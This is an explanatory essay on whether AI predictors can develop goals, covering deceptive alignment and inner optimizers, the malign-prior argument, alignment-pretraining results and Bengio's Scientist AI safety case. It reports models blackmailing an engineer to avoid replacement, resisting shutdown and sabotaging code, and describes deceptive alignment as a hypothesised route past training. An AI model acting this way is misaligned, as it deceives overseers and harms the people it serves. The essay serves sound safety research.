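Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that imitation makes strange goals less likely, because a model that learned from human writing will tend to have roughly human aims. They find it hard to imagine such a model consuming the world to count a pile of paperclips again. Roughly human aims can still be harmful, since human writing includes the words of tyrants. Salib and Goldstein also warn that reinforcement learning on difficult problems, which rewards a model for correct answers however it reaches them, may push newer models away from human habits.

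At the opposite extreme from the simulator view, some people picture a language model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. They think the model has aims of its own and plays the assistant only while that serves them. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a company trains a model to keep users engaged and the model learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole then behaves as if it had the goal of engaging the user, even though none of the characters has that goal.

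They give two reasons to expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from characters. Post-training may add little new, and adapting a character the model can already simulate is an easy way to satisfy the training objective. But they note that networks trained without human examples have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning. Those networks had no characters to adapt, so goal-directed behaviour can also arise without them.

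### Inner optimizers

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another possible source of goal-directed behaviour in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches through possible networks for one whose predictions have small errors. The network it finds might also search, by ranking several options against some standard. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer. People often compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who plan their lives around other things, such as music, and use contraception.

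Suppose developers train a model on records of chess games and reward it only for predicting the next move. Strong players look ahead, so a network that also looks ahead should predict their moves better than one that relies on memorised positions. Training may therefore produce a network that searches for good moves, even if the developers didn't intend it. This search is harmless by itself, because the network uses it to predict moves and it concerns only the board.

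The danger comes from a network that ranks its answers by their effects on the world. Such a network would survive training only if it kept predicting accurately. Hubinger and colleagues described how this could happen, which they called deceptive alignment. The network would need a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters. It would also have to understand that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect these changes to stop eventually. It would then have a reason to give accurate answers during training and pursue its goal later.

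The main objection is that training to predict fixed data gives no advantage to a network with a hidden goal. If one network has a hidden goal of causing a flood and another has no goals, but both put the probability of a flood at 0.3, they get the same score. The first network also has to keep track of its goal and work out when to hide it, which uses capacity that could have improved its predictions.

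*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also argues that, to cause a serious disaster, a predictor would usually have to understate the danger in many answers that fit together. If a disaster required twenty particular errors, and each occurred independently one time in ten, the chance of all twenty would be 1 in 10²⁰. Training that takes no account of an answer's consequences would not select for the rare networks that make all these errors.

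That example depends heavily on the errors being independent, and a hidden goal would make them occur together. The real argument relies instead on the assumptions that predictors with coordinated errors are rare among the networks training could start from, and that training does not favour them by accident. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that the data are fixed. A general-purpose search would help with many predictions, so training might well produce one, and it is hard to know how much further change would make it search for ways to influence events in the world.

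Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative" in 2019. They accepted that there is no problem to solve if mesa-optimizers are very unlikely to appear in advanced systems and nobody builds them on purpose.

### The malign-prior argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, argued that even Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction might be open to manipulation. His argument depends on the method's preference for short programs that fit the data, however long they take to run. Mark Xu explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, roughly as follows.

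1. Some very short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws.
2. In some of these universes intelligent life evolves, so the program comes to contain agents even though its code does not mention them.
3. The agents work out that someone in another universe may be using Solomonoff's method to make important decisions, and that events at certain places in their own universe may count as their program's output.
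4. They arrange for these events to match what the other person observes, which keeps their program among those that fit the data.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change the output to suit themselves.

Xu tries to estimate how short such a program could be, though all his figures are guesses. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and very complex patterns can develop. In the right programming language, these rules take about 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 for a rule for choosing which cell to read. The total is 16 bytes, and he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. He thinks any program that matches the observations of someone using Solomonoff's method to make an important decision would need at least a million bytes, so including a universe full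 of agents would add little to its length.

Solomonoff's proof that his method learns well does not rule this out, because it limits the total error and not the error in any one prediction. Suppose the honest programs predict a flood tonight, while manipulated programs predict none and hold 95% of the weight. The method gives the flood a probability of 0.05, low enough for the river authority to keep the gate shut. When the flood comes, the method permanently discards the manipulated programs. Under the logarithmic rule, the mistake adds about 4.3 bits to the total error. If the shortest honest program is a million bytes long, the proof allows a total error of 8 million bits.

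Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the cheating into it. The agents it simulates decide to cheat, just as a program that simulated our world would contain thieves without any code about theft.

A better objection is that the agents face an almost impossible task. They can't tell from inside their universe which cells the program reads, or whether it reads any. Xu thinks they could aim at many of the simplest candidates at once. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that life has to evolve fairly early in a simple universe, and that its descendants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate ours. Its author used to reject Christiano's argument but now thinks it isn't obviously flawed, because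 Solomonoff's method doesn't assume it is running on a machine inside the world it predicts, and it might adopt odd hypotheses to explain why its data come from such a place. The author still guesses that the method isn't malign in practice.

A machine that people could actually build, such as a language model, does too little computation per word for a civilisation to evolve inside it. But *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that the worry doesn't really depend on Solomonoff's method. A very capable predictor might reason that powerful beings have a motive to simulate it, conclude that its evidence probably comes from them, and shift its forecasts to match. Someone else could exploit this strange belief, but the predictor still wouldn't have a goal. This seems the least urgent of the three ways agency could enter a predictor.

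### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

Most reported cases of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown involve models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning and then run as agents, usually with a goal in their instructions. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how a pure predictor would behave, but some research into their causes suggests that the text the models learned to predict contributed to the behaviour.

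In the best-known test, from 2025, researchers placed models from several companies in a fictional office, gave them tools such as email, and let them discover that someone planned to replace them. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) suggests that the wording of such tests matters. It used a version of the test without three passages from the original instructions, which had given the model a secret scratchpad, described independence from the user as a strength, and reminded it to keep pursuing its goals. The instructions still assigned a goal, such as serving American, British or Chinese interests. The researchers tested OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b and several versions that they had trained further, and none blackmailed anyone. In a related test of whether a model would kill, gpt-oss-20b and some of these versions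 did so in a combined 2 of 1,676 samples. The original test used different models, so the result doesn't prove that the missing passages caused the blackmail. It does show that an assigned goal and an opportunity were not enough to make these models blackmail anyone.

Larger models still misbehave in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers while working as autonomous agents.

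A pure imitator given the start of a story about misbehaviour should tend to continue the misbehaviour. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether post-trained models do this by giving them records in which they had apparently already begun to misbehave. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94% of the time, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku did so only about 58% of the time. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size, probably because newer models have had better safety training. Most models pointed out the earlier misbehaviour in fewer than 10% of cases, though Claude 4.5 Opus did so in about 48%, the highest rate.

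In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude models had blackmailed people mainly because of a gap in their safety training, rather than because post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model acted as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. It treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

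Several results support this explanation. In a related test in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that a reduced version of the company's alignment training only slightly lowered the rate of misbehaviour in a smaller model. The most direct evidence came from training models on invented documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

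Anthropic now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil (Euronews, 2026). If so, reinforcement learning did not create the tendency, and a model trained only to predict text might also write the blackmail email if someone put it in the same scene. This would be implicit agency in the sense that no designer specified it. But the experiments fit role play better than a stable desire to survive, because changing the character's name or the stories the model was trained on changed the behaviour.

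A model can resist shutdown without wanting to survive. Schlatter and colleagues, cited in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, found that models resisted shutdown when they had not yet completed an objective. A model pursuing an unfinished task has an instrumental reason to keep running, as the paperclip maximizer does. A predictor that returns a probability and stops has no unfinished task, so it lacks this reason.

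### Changing what models read about AI

If models imitate the AIs described in their training data, changing the amount of text about AIs should change their behaviour. The results so far are mixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly more generally. For example, models trained to write insecure code have later produced text expressing a wish to harm humans. The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version, and varied how much of the misaligned version the models saw at the start. They then trained the models on the aligned version, and finally on misaligned answers to a narrow task.

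Early exposure had little effect on how far the bad behaviour spread when the narrow task was easy. When the task was hard, more exposure increased the ratio of spread to change on the task itself from about 0.20 to about 0.37. The researchers could not repeat the experiment with ordinary language because that would have required training many large models from scratch.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained only four main language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs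 behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based ones.

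| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These base models were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the results are some of the most relevant evidence about pure predictors. They show that text about AI can change which action a model predicts an AI assistant will take. Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while bad examples had a small effect that did not.

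The 45% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. The ordinary model may have made only a weak prediction about what an AI would do. The test also records only a single choice between two written options, and a model can predict that an AI assistant would deceive its developers without being likely to deceive anyone when it forecasts a flood.

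After post-training, and with a prompt that told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had also read about well-behaved AI. But the model that had read extra documents about bad behaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that reading about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Each model was trained only once because of the cost, and all four were far less capable than the best models of the time.

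### Looking for plans inside a network

Researchers can also look directly for the kind of inner search that Hubinger and colleagues described. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked inside three families of language models for signs of words the models had not yet written. In all three families, the signs were stronger in larger models. Whether a model gathered the information at a particular point in the text, such as the end of a line, depended on its size and design.

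Such signs do not prove that a model is planning. The numbers that follow 0, 2, 4, 6 are easy to predict, but a model doesn't need a plan to write them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set a stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Under this test, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

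Researchers gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model must have selected "accountant" before writing the article. The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, while the smallest models always wrote "a". The researchers then located the internal features that represented the future word. Switching these features off made the models worse at producing "an", and strengthening them fivefold in models that had failed made those models much better at it.

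The models rarely made longer plans. When the researchers gave them the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified the rhyming word in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. Earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did. After a line about grabbing a carrot, it chose "rabbit" and then built the next line around a starving rabbit.

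*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) shows that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out general search procedures, and that developers can train them to do so. An inner optimizer is therefore possible in the kind of network that companies already use. However, the planning that researchers have found in the Qwen-3 models concerns the next few words, as when a model chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the models plan for anything outside the text.

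### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

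A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to pick two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, to build the tallest possible tower. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 centimetres. Suppose a separate test of the model's measuring skill implies that it could average 17 if it took enough care. If its towers average 16, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

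The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed, and many took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Encouraging the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

These results are evidence against the assumption that a capable model automatically uses its full ability to pursue whatever goal it has. However, they date from early 2025, and the researchers could not systematically test the reasoning models of that time. All eight models had also been through post-training, and the experimenters gave each one its goal. The score measures how hard a model works towards that goal, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model had a goal before it was given one.

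## Scientist AI, a design for a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped create modern AI, thinks a machine could learn from human writing without imitating the writers' goals. His Scientist AI is the most developed design for a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it.

Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety." His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. He wants to prevent this kind of behaviour.

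### From a research plan to a safety case

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals. It would also have very few affordances, because it would only return probabilities, and each properly posed question would have just one correct probability.

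The 2025 design has two parts. A world model produces theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, which has rules that fit on one page but takes a large neural network to play well. The program AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from the rules. In the same way, a compact theory of the world could generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine.

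However, AlphaGo's developers gave it the rules of Go, while Scientist AI would have to discover the rules of the world it models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have generally been less successful when the machine has to learn the world model. They compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. The searcher can guess where the next peak might be, but can never be sure of having found them all.

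The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026, adds formal definitions and proofs. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio had felt desperate about AI three years earlier but was now convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. His optimism is based on a theory, not a working system. When the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, asked what had changed his mind, Bengio said it was mostly the roughly eight months he had spent on mathematical work.

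### Separating what people say from what is true

The design's first step is to rewrite the training data. Suppose the company that runs the flood gate issues a press release saying "The relief gate works." An ordinary language model would learn to write this sentence in similar documents. Scientist AI's software would instead store a record that is true even if the gate is broken, such as "The gate company's press release of 3 May 2026 stated that the relief gate works."

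The software records something as a plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. For everything else, it records who said what, and when. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the example of a Flat Earth Society web page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The software records only that this claim appeared on the page in 2025. Recording who said it turns even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into a true statement.

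The machine must then estimate whether the plain statement "The relief gate works" is true. Whenever a record reports that someone asserted X, the machine must be trained to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. It therefore treats a saboteur's letter as evidence about the saboteur and the gate, not as a style to copy. A question in the plain form is about the gate itself, regardless of what a saboteur or an engineer would write.

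This works only if the plain form comes to mean "true" inside the machine. The LawZero team assumes that it will, because one fact can explain many different claims. For example, a working gate would explain the press release, an inspector's report and the dry fields downstream.

A toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows why a predictor might benefit from tracking truth. Each text makes two claims, which are either both true or both random. Suppose half the texts are truthful and each claim has ten possible answers. A predictor that ignores truthfulness gives the correct second answer a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. A predictor that checks the first claim can predict the second more accurately. If the first claim is true, the text is probably truthful, and the probability rises to about 0.92. If it is false, the probability falls to 0.1.

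The false claims in this toy world are random, but people often repeat the same falsehoods. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that language models reproduce common human errors on the TruthfulQA test, and that this fits a training objective with no built-in preference for truth. A widely shared myth can explain what people say roughly as well as a fact can. Scientist AI would have measurements and proofs to weigh against myths, which should help in physics and medicine, but it would have less such evidence for questions about a government's intentions.

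The rewriting software could also make mistakes. If it stored the press release's claim as a plain fact, the machine would treat the gate as certain to work. The 2026 paper specifies what this software must do but does not provide a finished algorithm.

### Estimating the answer

The next step is to train a neural network, called the Predictor, to estimate how probable each statement is given all the records. The correct answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior on the evidence using Bayes' theorem. The prior is meant to be neutral and to favour shorter theories.

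Suppose that 90% of gates like this one work. The company would issue its press release 95% of the time if the gate worked, and 60% of the time if it didn't. The release then raises the probability that the gate works only slightly:

P(works | release) = (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

The data also include a sensor reading from a recent test, in which the gate failed to move. Working gates fail to move in 2% of tests, and broken ones in 70%. If each of the two pieces of evidence depends only on the state of the gate, combining them lowers the probability to about 0.29. The Predictor should return 0.29 however many times the company repeats its claim, as long as the repetitions add no new evidence.

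The Predictor can answer immediately or use a second component, the Explainer, which suggests relevant statements such as "The gate's motor has failed." The Predictor estimates how probable each suggestion is and averages over the possibilities. People can then read the suggestions to see what the answer depended on. Neither component keeps a memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry a plan from one answer to the next.

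Some questions have no correct probability. If someone asks how likely a flood is given that it both rained and did not rain all day, any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could then choose answers that influence people, so the system has to detect and reject contradictory questions.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised the related objection that several models of the world might fit all the data but give different answers about things nobody has observed, and that a superintelligent machine could choose between them without anyone noticing. The ideal posterior doesn't allow this choice, because it averages over the models. If two equally probable models put the chance of a flood at 0.1 and 0.7, the correct answer is 0.4. But a real network that had found only the first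 model would return 0.1, and its users might not know that the second existed.

A network may also learn something that it cannot express in words. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out rather than what a person would say. Scientist AI partly addresses this problem by letting people ask about the facts directly. But if the Predictor detected a fault from a pattern of vibrations that engineers had no words for, the Explainer could not describe the pattern. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the problem as only partly solved.

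### Deciding whether to release the answer

The last step decides whether anyone sees the 0.29. A scaffold passes the question to the Predictor and checks the answer with a guardrail. People first name a harmful event H, such as a flood that kills many residents. The guardrail then asks the Predictor how probable H is if the system releases the answer, and how probable it is if the system withholds it. It compares the two using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

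increase in harm = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

If this increase reaches a threshold α, the system returns "no prediction".

Suppose the river authority asks whether the gate works. The Predictor estimates that the chance of a deadly flood is 1% if the system withholds the answer and 0.4% if it releases it, because the authority would repair the gate. Since releasing the answer lowers the risk, the system releases its answer of 0.29. If someone who had threatened the valley asked the same question, releasing the answer might raise the estimate from 1% to 3%. That is an increase of about 1.12 in log-odds, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. A rise from 50% to 52% would be an increase of only 0.08, because log-odds are more sensitive to changes in the probability of rare events.

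The guardrail covers only the harms that people name, and it treats withholding an answer as safe. But if the Predictor forecast that a flood warning would cause a deadly stampede and underestimated the flood itself, the system would withhold the warning and people could drown. According to the paper, situations where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

The guardrail also relies on the Predictor it is supposed to check. If the Predictor has not learned that releasing an answer can affect H, it will give the same estimate in both cases, so the increase will be zero and the system will release the answer. The LawZero team therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, but the system would still tend to release an answer about a particular danger if the Predictor had not learned about that danger.

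Some answers are self-fulfilling, like the bank-run forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has the scaffold choose between these fixed points by a written rule, such as preferring the least harmful. Under that rule, the scaffold would announce 0.1, which makes a run unlikely. If there is no fixed point, it can release the forecast that comes closest to being one. This is a reasonable solution, though someone has to decide which futures count as less harmful. That decision puts a goal in the scaffold's code, where people can at least read it and argue about it.

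### Consequence invariance

The guardrail takes consequences into account when the system is in use, but the paper's basic rule forbids this in training. Nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to cause. The rule covers the objective, the procedure that adjusts the network, and the choice between saved versions of it.

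The design forbids rewarding the Predictor when users like its answers or when a company profits from them. It also forbids some ordinary engineering, such as releasing two versions of a flood forecaster for a month and keeping the more accurate one. That version might have been more accurate because people's reactions to its forecasts made the river easier to predict. The developers must instead choose using data they had before releasing either one.

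The rule allows the Predictor to learn about consequences. Developers can train it to answer "What would happen if the system announced a 90% chance of a bank run?", because they score the answer against the posterior, not by whether a bank run would be good or bad. They can also record what happens after the system's release and add those records to the data for a later training run, but they can't use them as rewards in the current one.

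Companies would struggle to follow this strictly, since they normally drop products that fail and improve the ones that sell. If LawZero or its customers chose each new generation of Predictor by how well the last one had worked, consequences would influence the selection again. The paper excludes this kind of selection, so the safety case depends on how an organisation behaves for years as well as on the code.

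The paper also gives a formal definition. Take any way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every event's prior probability. For example, it might swap heads and tails for all fair coins tossed after the system's release. Call the relabelling σ. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question it can answer,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

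where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to *y* when told *x*. In other words, it must treat futures alike if nothing but their labels distinguishes them. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling both the old network and the new one leaves the probability of moving from one to the other unchanged. The team proves that the ideal posterior satisfies the first definition.

One of its examples shows what the definition rules out. A counter on a number line moves one step right or left at a time. The Predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and this becomes the true probability as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore keep the counter near +5 by announcing 0.75 whenever the counter was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

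When left and right are swapped, invariance requires the forecast of a right step at +3 to equal the forecast of a left step at −3. A Predictor that steered towards +5 would forecast a right step with probability 0.75 at both positions. This breaks the rule, because a left step at −3 would then have probability 0.25. But a Predictor that steered towards zero would give 0.25 to a right step at +3 and 0.25 to a left step at −3, which the rule permits. The definition therefore blocks steering only when a symmetry links the target to some alternative. Nobody has shown how many such symmetries the real world has for something like a coup or a pandemic.

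The team requires the training process to be invariant, but not every network it produces along the way, because an untrained network makes arbitrary errors. The team also accepts that outsiders would struggle to verify the formal property from a system's behaviour, and that the exact relationship between the basic rule and the formal definition needs more work.

### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a harmful Predictor by chance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. The ideal posterior determines these log-odds, so whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on the best estimate available from the data.

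The paper then groups networks by loss, a number that measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Networks with nearly equal loss belong to the same band. The theorem states that at every point in training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes networks before training. If a network's parameters were set at random many times and the resulting networks were sorted into bands, some share of each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

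Suppose that at most one in 10¹² networks in any band is dangerous, and that training raises this share at most a thousandfold. The bound on the probability of a dangerous network is then 10³ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If training could raise the share by a factor of 10¹¹, the bound would be 0.1. At a factor of 10¹², it would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

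The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share was at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Training may also move networks between bands, but the overall share is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed the highest share in any of them. The mathematics is correct, so the dispute is about how large C_bad and R_shell are.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

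The argument that R_shell is small applies to disasters that require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, Scientist AI is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users. If each user's decline involved 100 critical moments, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies.

As in the earlier example of twenty errors, the team can't multiply the chances together, so they give a geometric argument in an appendix. Suppose the Predictor answers a million questions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. If its errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question, about 1% of the total squared error will fall on those 10,000. By the paper's formula, the chance that 10% or more falls on them is less than 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰.

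However, a network answers all the questions with the same parameters, so its errors are not separate. A small change to those parameters could make it underestimate every kind of psychological harm at once. The team replies that such broad errors would usually raise the loss and move the network to a different band. It also concedes that its estimate could fail if the harmful errors lay in directions that the loss barely penalises. R_shell is the largest share in any band, so a large share in one band is enough to spoil the bound.

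Nobody can measure R_shell directly, because almost no network with random parameters predicts well. In 2025, before the theorem existed, a commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discussed the same hypothetical procedure, which draws a network's parameters at random until its loss is low. He said he didn't think people considered this safer than ordinary training. The safety case needs almost every network found this way to be harmless, and intuitions about such networks are weak evidence either way.

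### Why training might not favour them

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. If training uses no information about which networks would cause H, it does not directly favour those networks. But training still favours some networks over others with the same loss, based on features such as how their errors change when the parameters change slightly. These features could correlate with danger by accident.

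Suppose training strongly favours networks that contain a general-purpose planner. If one in a million of those networks is dangerous, compared with one in 10¹² in the band as a whole, training could raise the dangerous share by a factor of a million, but the bound would still be only one in a million. For the bound to reach 0.1, about one in ten of the favoured networks would have to be dangerous. The main question is therefore whether the features that make a network easy to find also tend to make it dangerous.

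The paper treats inner optimizers, learned planning processes that might pursue goals of their own, the same way. The bound counts dangerous Predictors however they became dangerous, so it covers a network with a secret planner as well as one with unlucky errors. A planner with a hidden goal would still have to give wrong answers to questions about harm. The theorem is therefore broader than a guarantee that no planner will appear, but it does not show that planners are rare.

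The main assumptions differ in how much support they have:

| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Few networks at any given loss are dangerous | An argument from coordination, with no proof for any specific harm |
| Training does not greatly favour dangerous networks | An argument from consequence invariance |
| The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |
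| Plain statements mean what people take them to mean | An informal argument that experiments could test |
| The prior and the data are neutral | Required of the developers |

The third assumption matters because the guardrail judges answers one at a time, and several acceptable answers could be dangerous together. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and ten answers each raise the log-odds of a deadly flood by 0.4. The system releases all ten, and if their effects add up, the chance of the flood rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Tracking the total across answers would help, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

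A simpler result holds without the first two assumptions. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and if that posterior is safe behind the guardrail, so is the Predictor. This result doesn't depend on which networks training favours, but it describes a limit that no real system reaches.

### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem concerns a Predictor that develops harmful tendencies of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* explicitly excludes misuse of an honest Predictor and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, even though the Predictor may be part of them.

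Mistakes could be very serious even without any deception. If no record suggested that a new virus could spread through the air, the ideal posterior might give this a low probability, and the guardrail might release unsafe instructions for handling the virus. The Predictor would still not be dangerous by the paper's definition, because the posterior used to judge it would be based on the same incomplete records.

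The guarantee also covers only one Predictor at a time. It does not address Predictors that influence each other, deliberate corruption of the training data, or questions designed to trick the system. The rewriting step should give some protection against hidden commands, since the Predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote, not as an order. An attack on the rewriting software could bypass this protection.

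LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats the main exclusions but says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Moving towards the ideal posterior makes a Predictor more accurate and leaves less room for deception, but a more accurate Predictor is also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

### Does the line between predictor and agent hold?

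Critics of the 2025 plan doubted anyone could separate predictors from agents so cleanly. One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a system that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. He also thought a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself, even if nobody told it about its situation.

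Another participant replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends largely on training. At one extreme, developers might reward a system based on a company's share price after years of decisions, and at the other, they score each answer directly and ignore its effects. The second kind of system could still become an agent, but this seems much less likely because its training never rewarded answers for their effects. The reply is persuasive about the Predictor, but the chess example is still a good reason not to assume that a whole system is harmless because one component has no goals.

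The critic accepted that the design probably pushes away from agency but expected its protections to fail at superhuman ability. The 2026 theorem partly answers this objection, since its bound does not get worse merely because the Predictor becomes more capable. But the two numbers in the bound could change with the size and design of the network, and nobody knows how.

### Cost and competition

When LawZero launched, Bengio said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Otherwise the agent could outwit it. LawZero therefore has to keep up with companies that spend vastly more. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that the design could use much of the same data and many of the same techniques as today's models, and need not cost more to train. But LawZero had raised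 only about $35 million from philanthropists, and a frontier model would cost billions.

LawZero could save money by adapting an existing language model, which was its short-term plan in 2025. But the safety case requires a Predictor trained only on rewritten data, so it does not cover an adapted model, which has already learned to imitate people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests that experiments on adapted models could still show whether the method makes them more honest.

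*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 plan, argues that Scientist AI would always lag behind systems that can explore, partly because a machine cannot learn what causes what by observation alone. Records of other people's experiments would help it learn causes, but waiting for people to run new experiments would still be slow.

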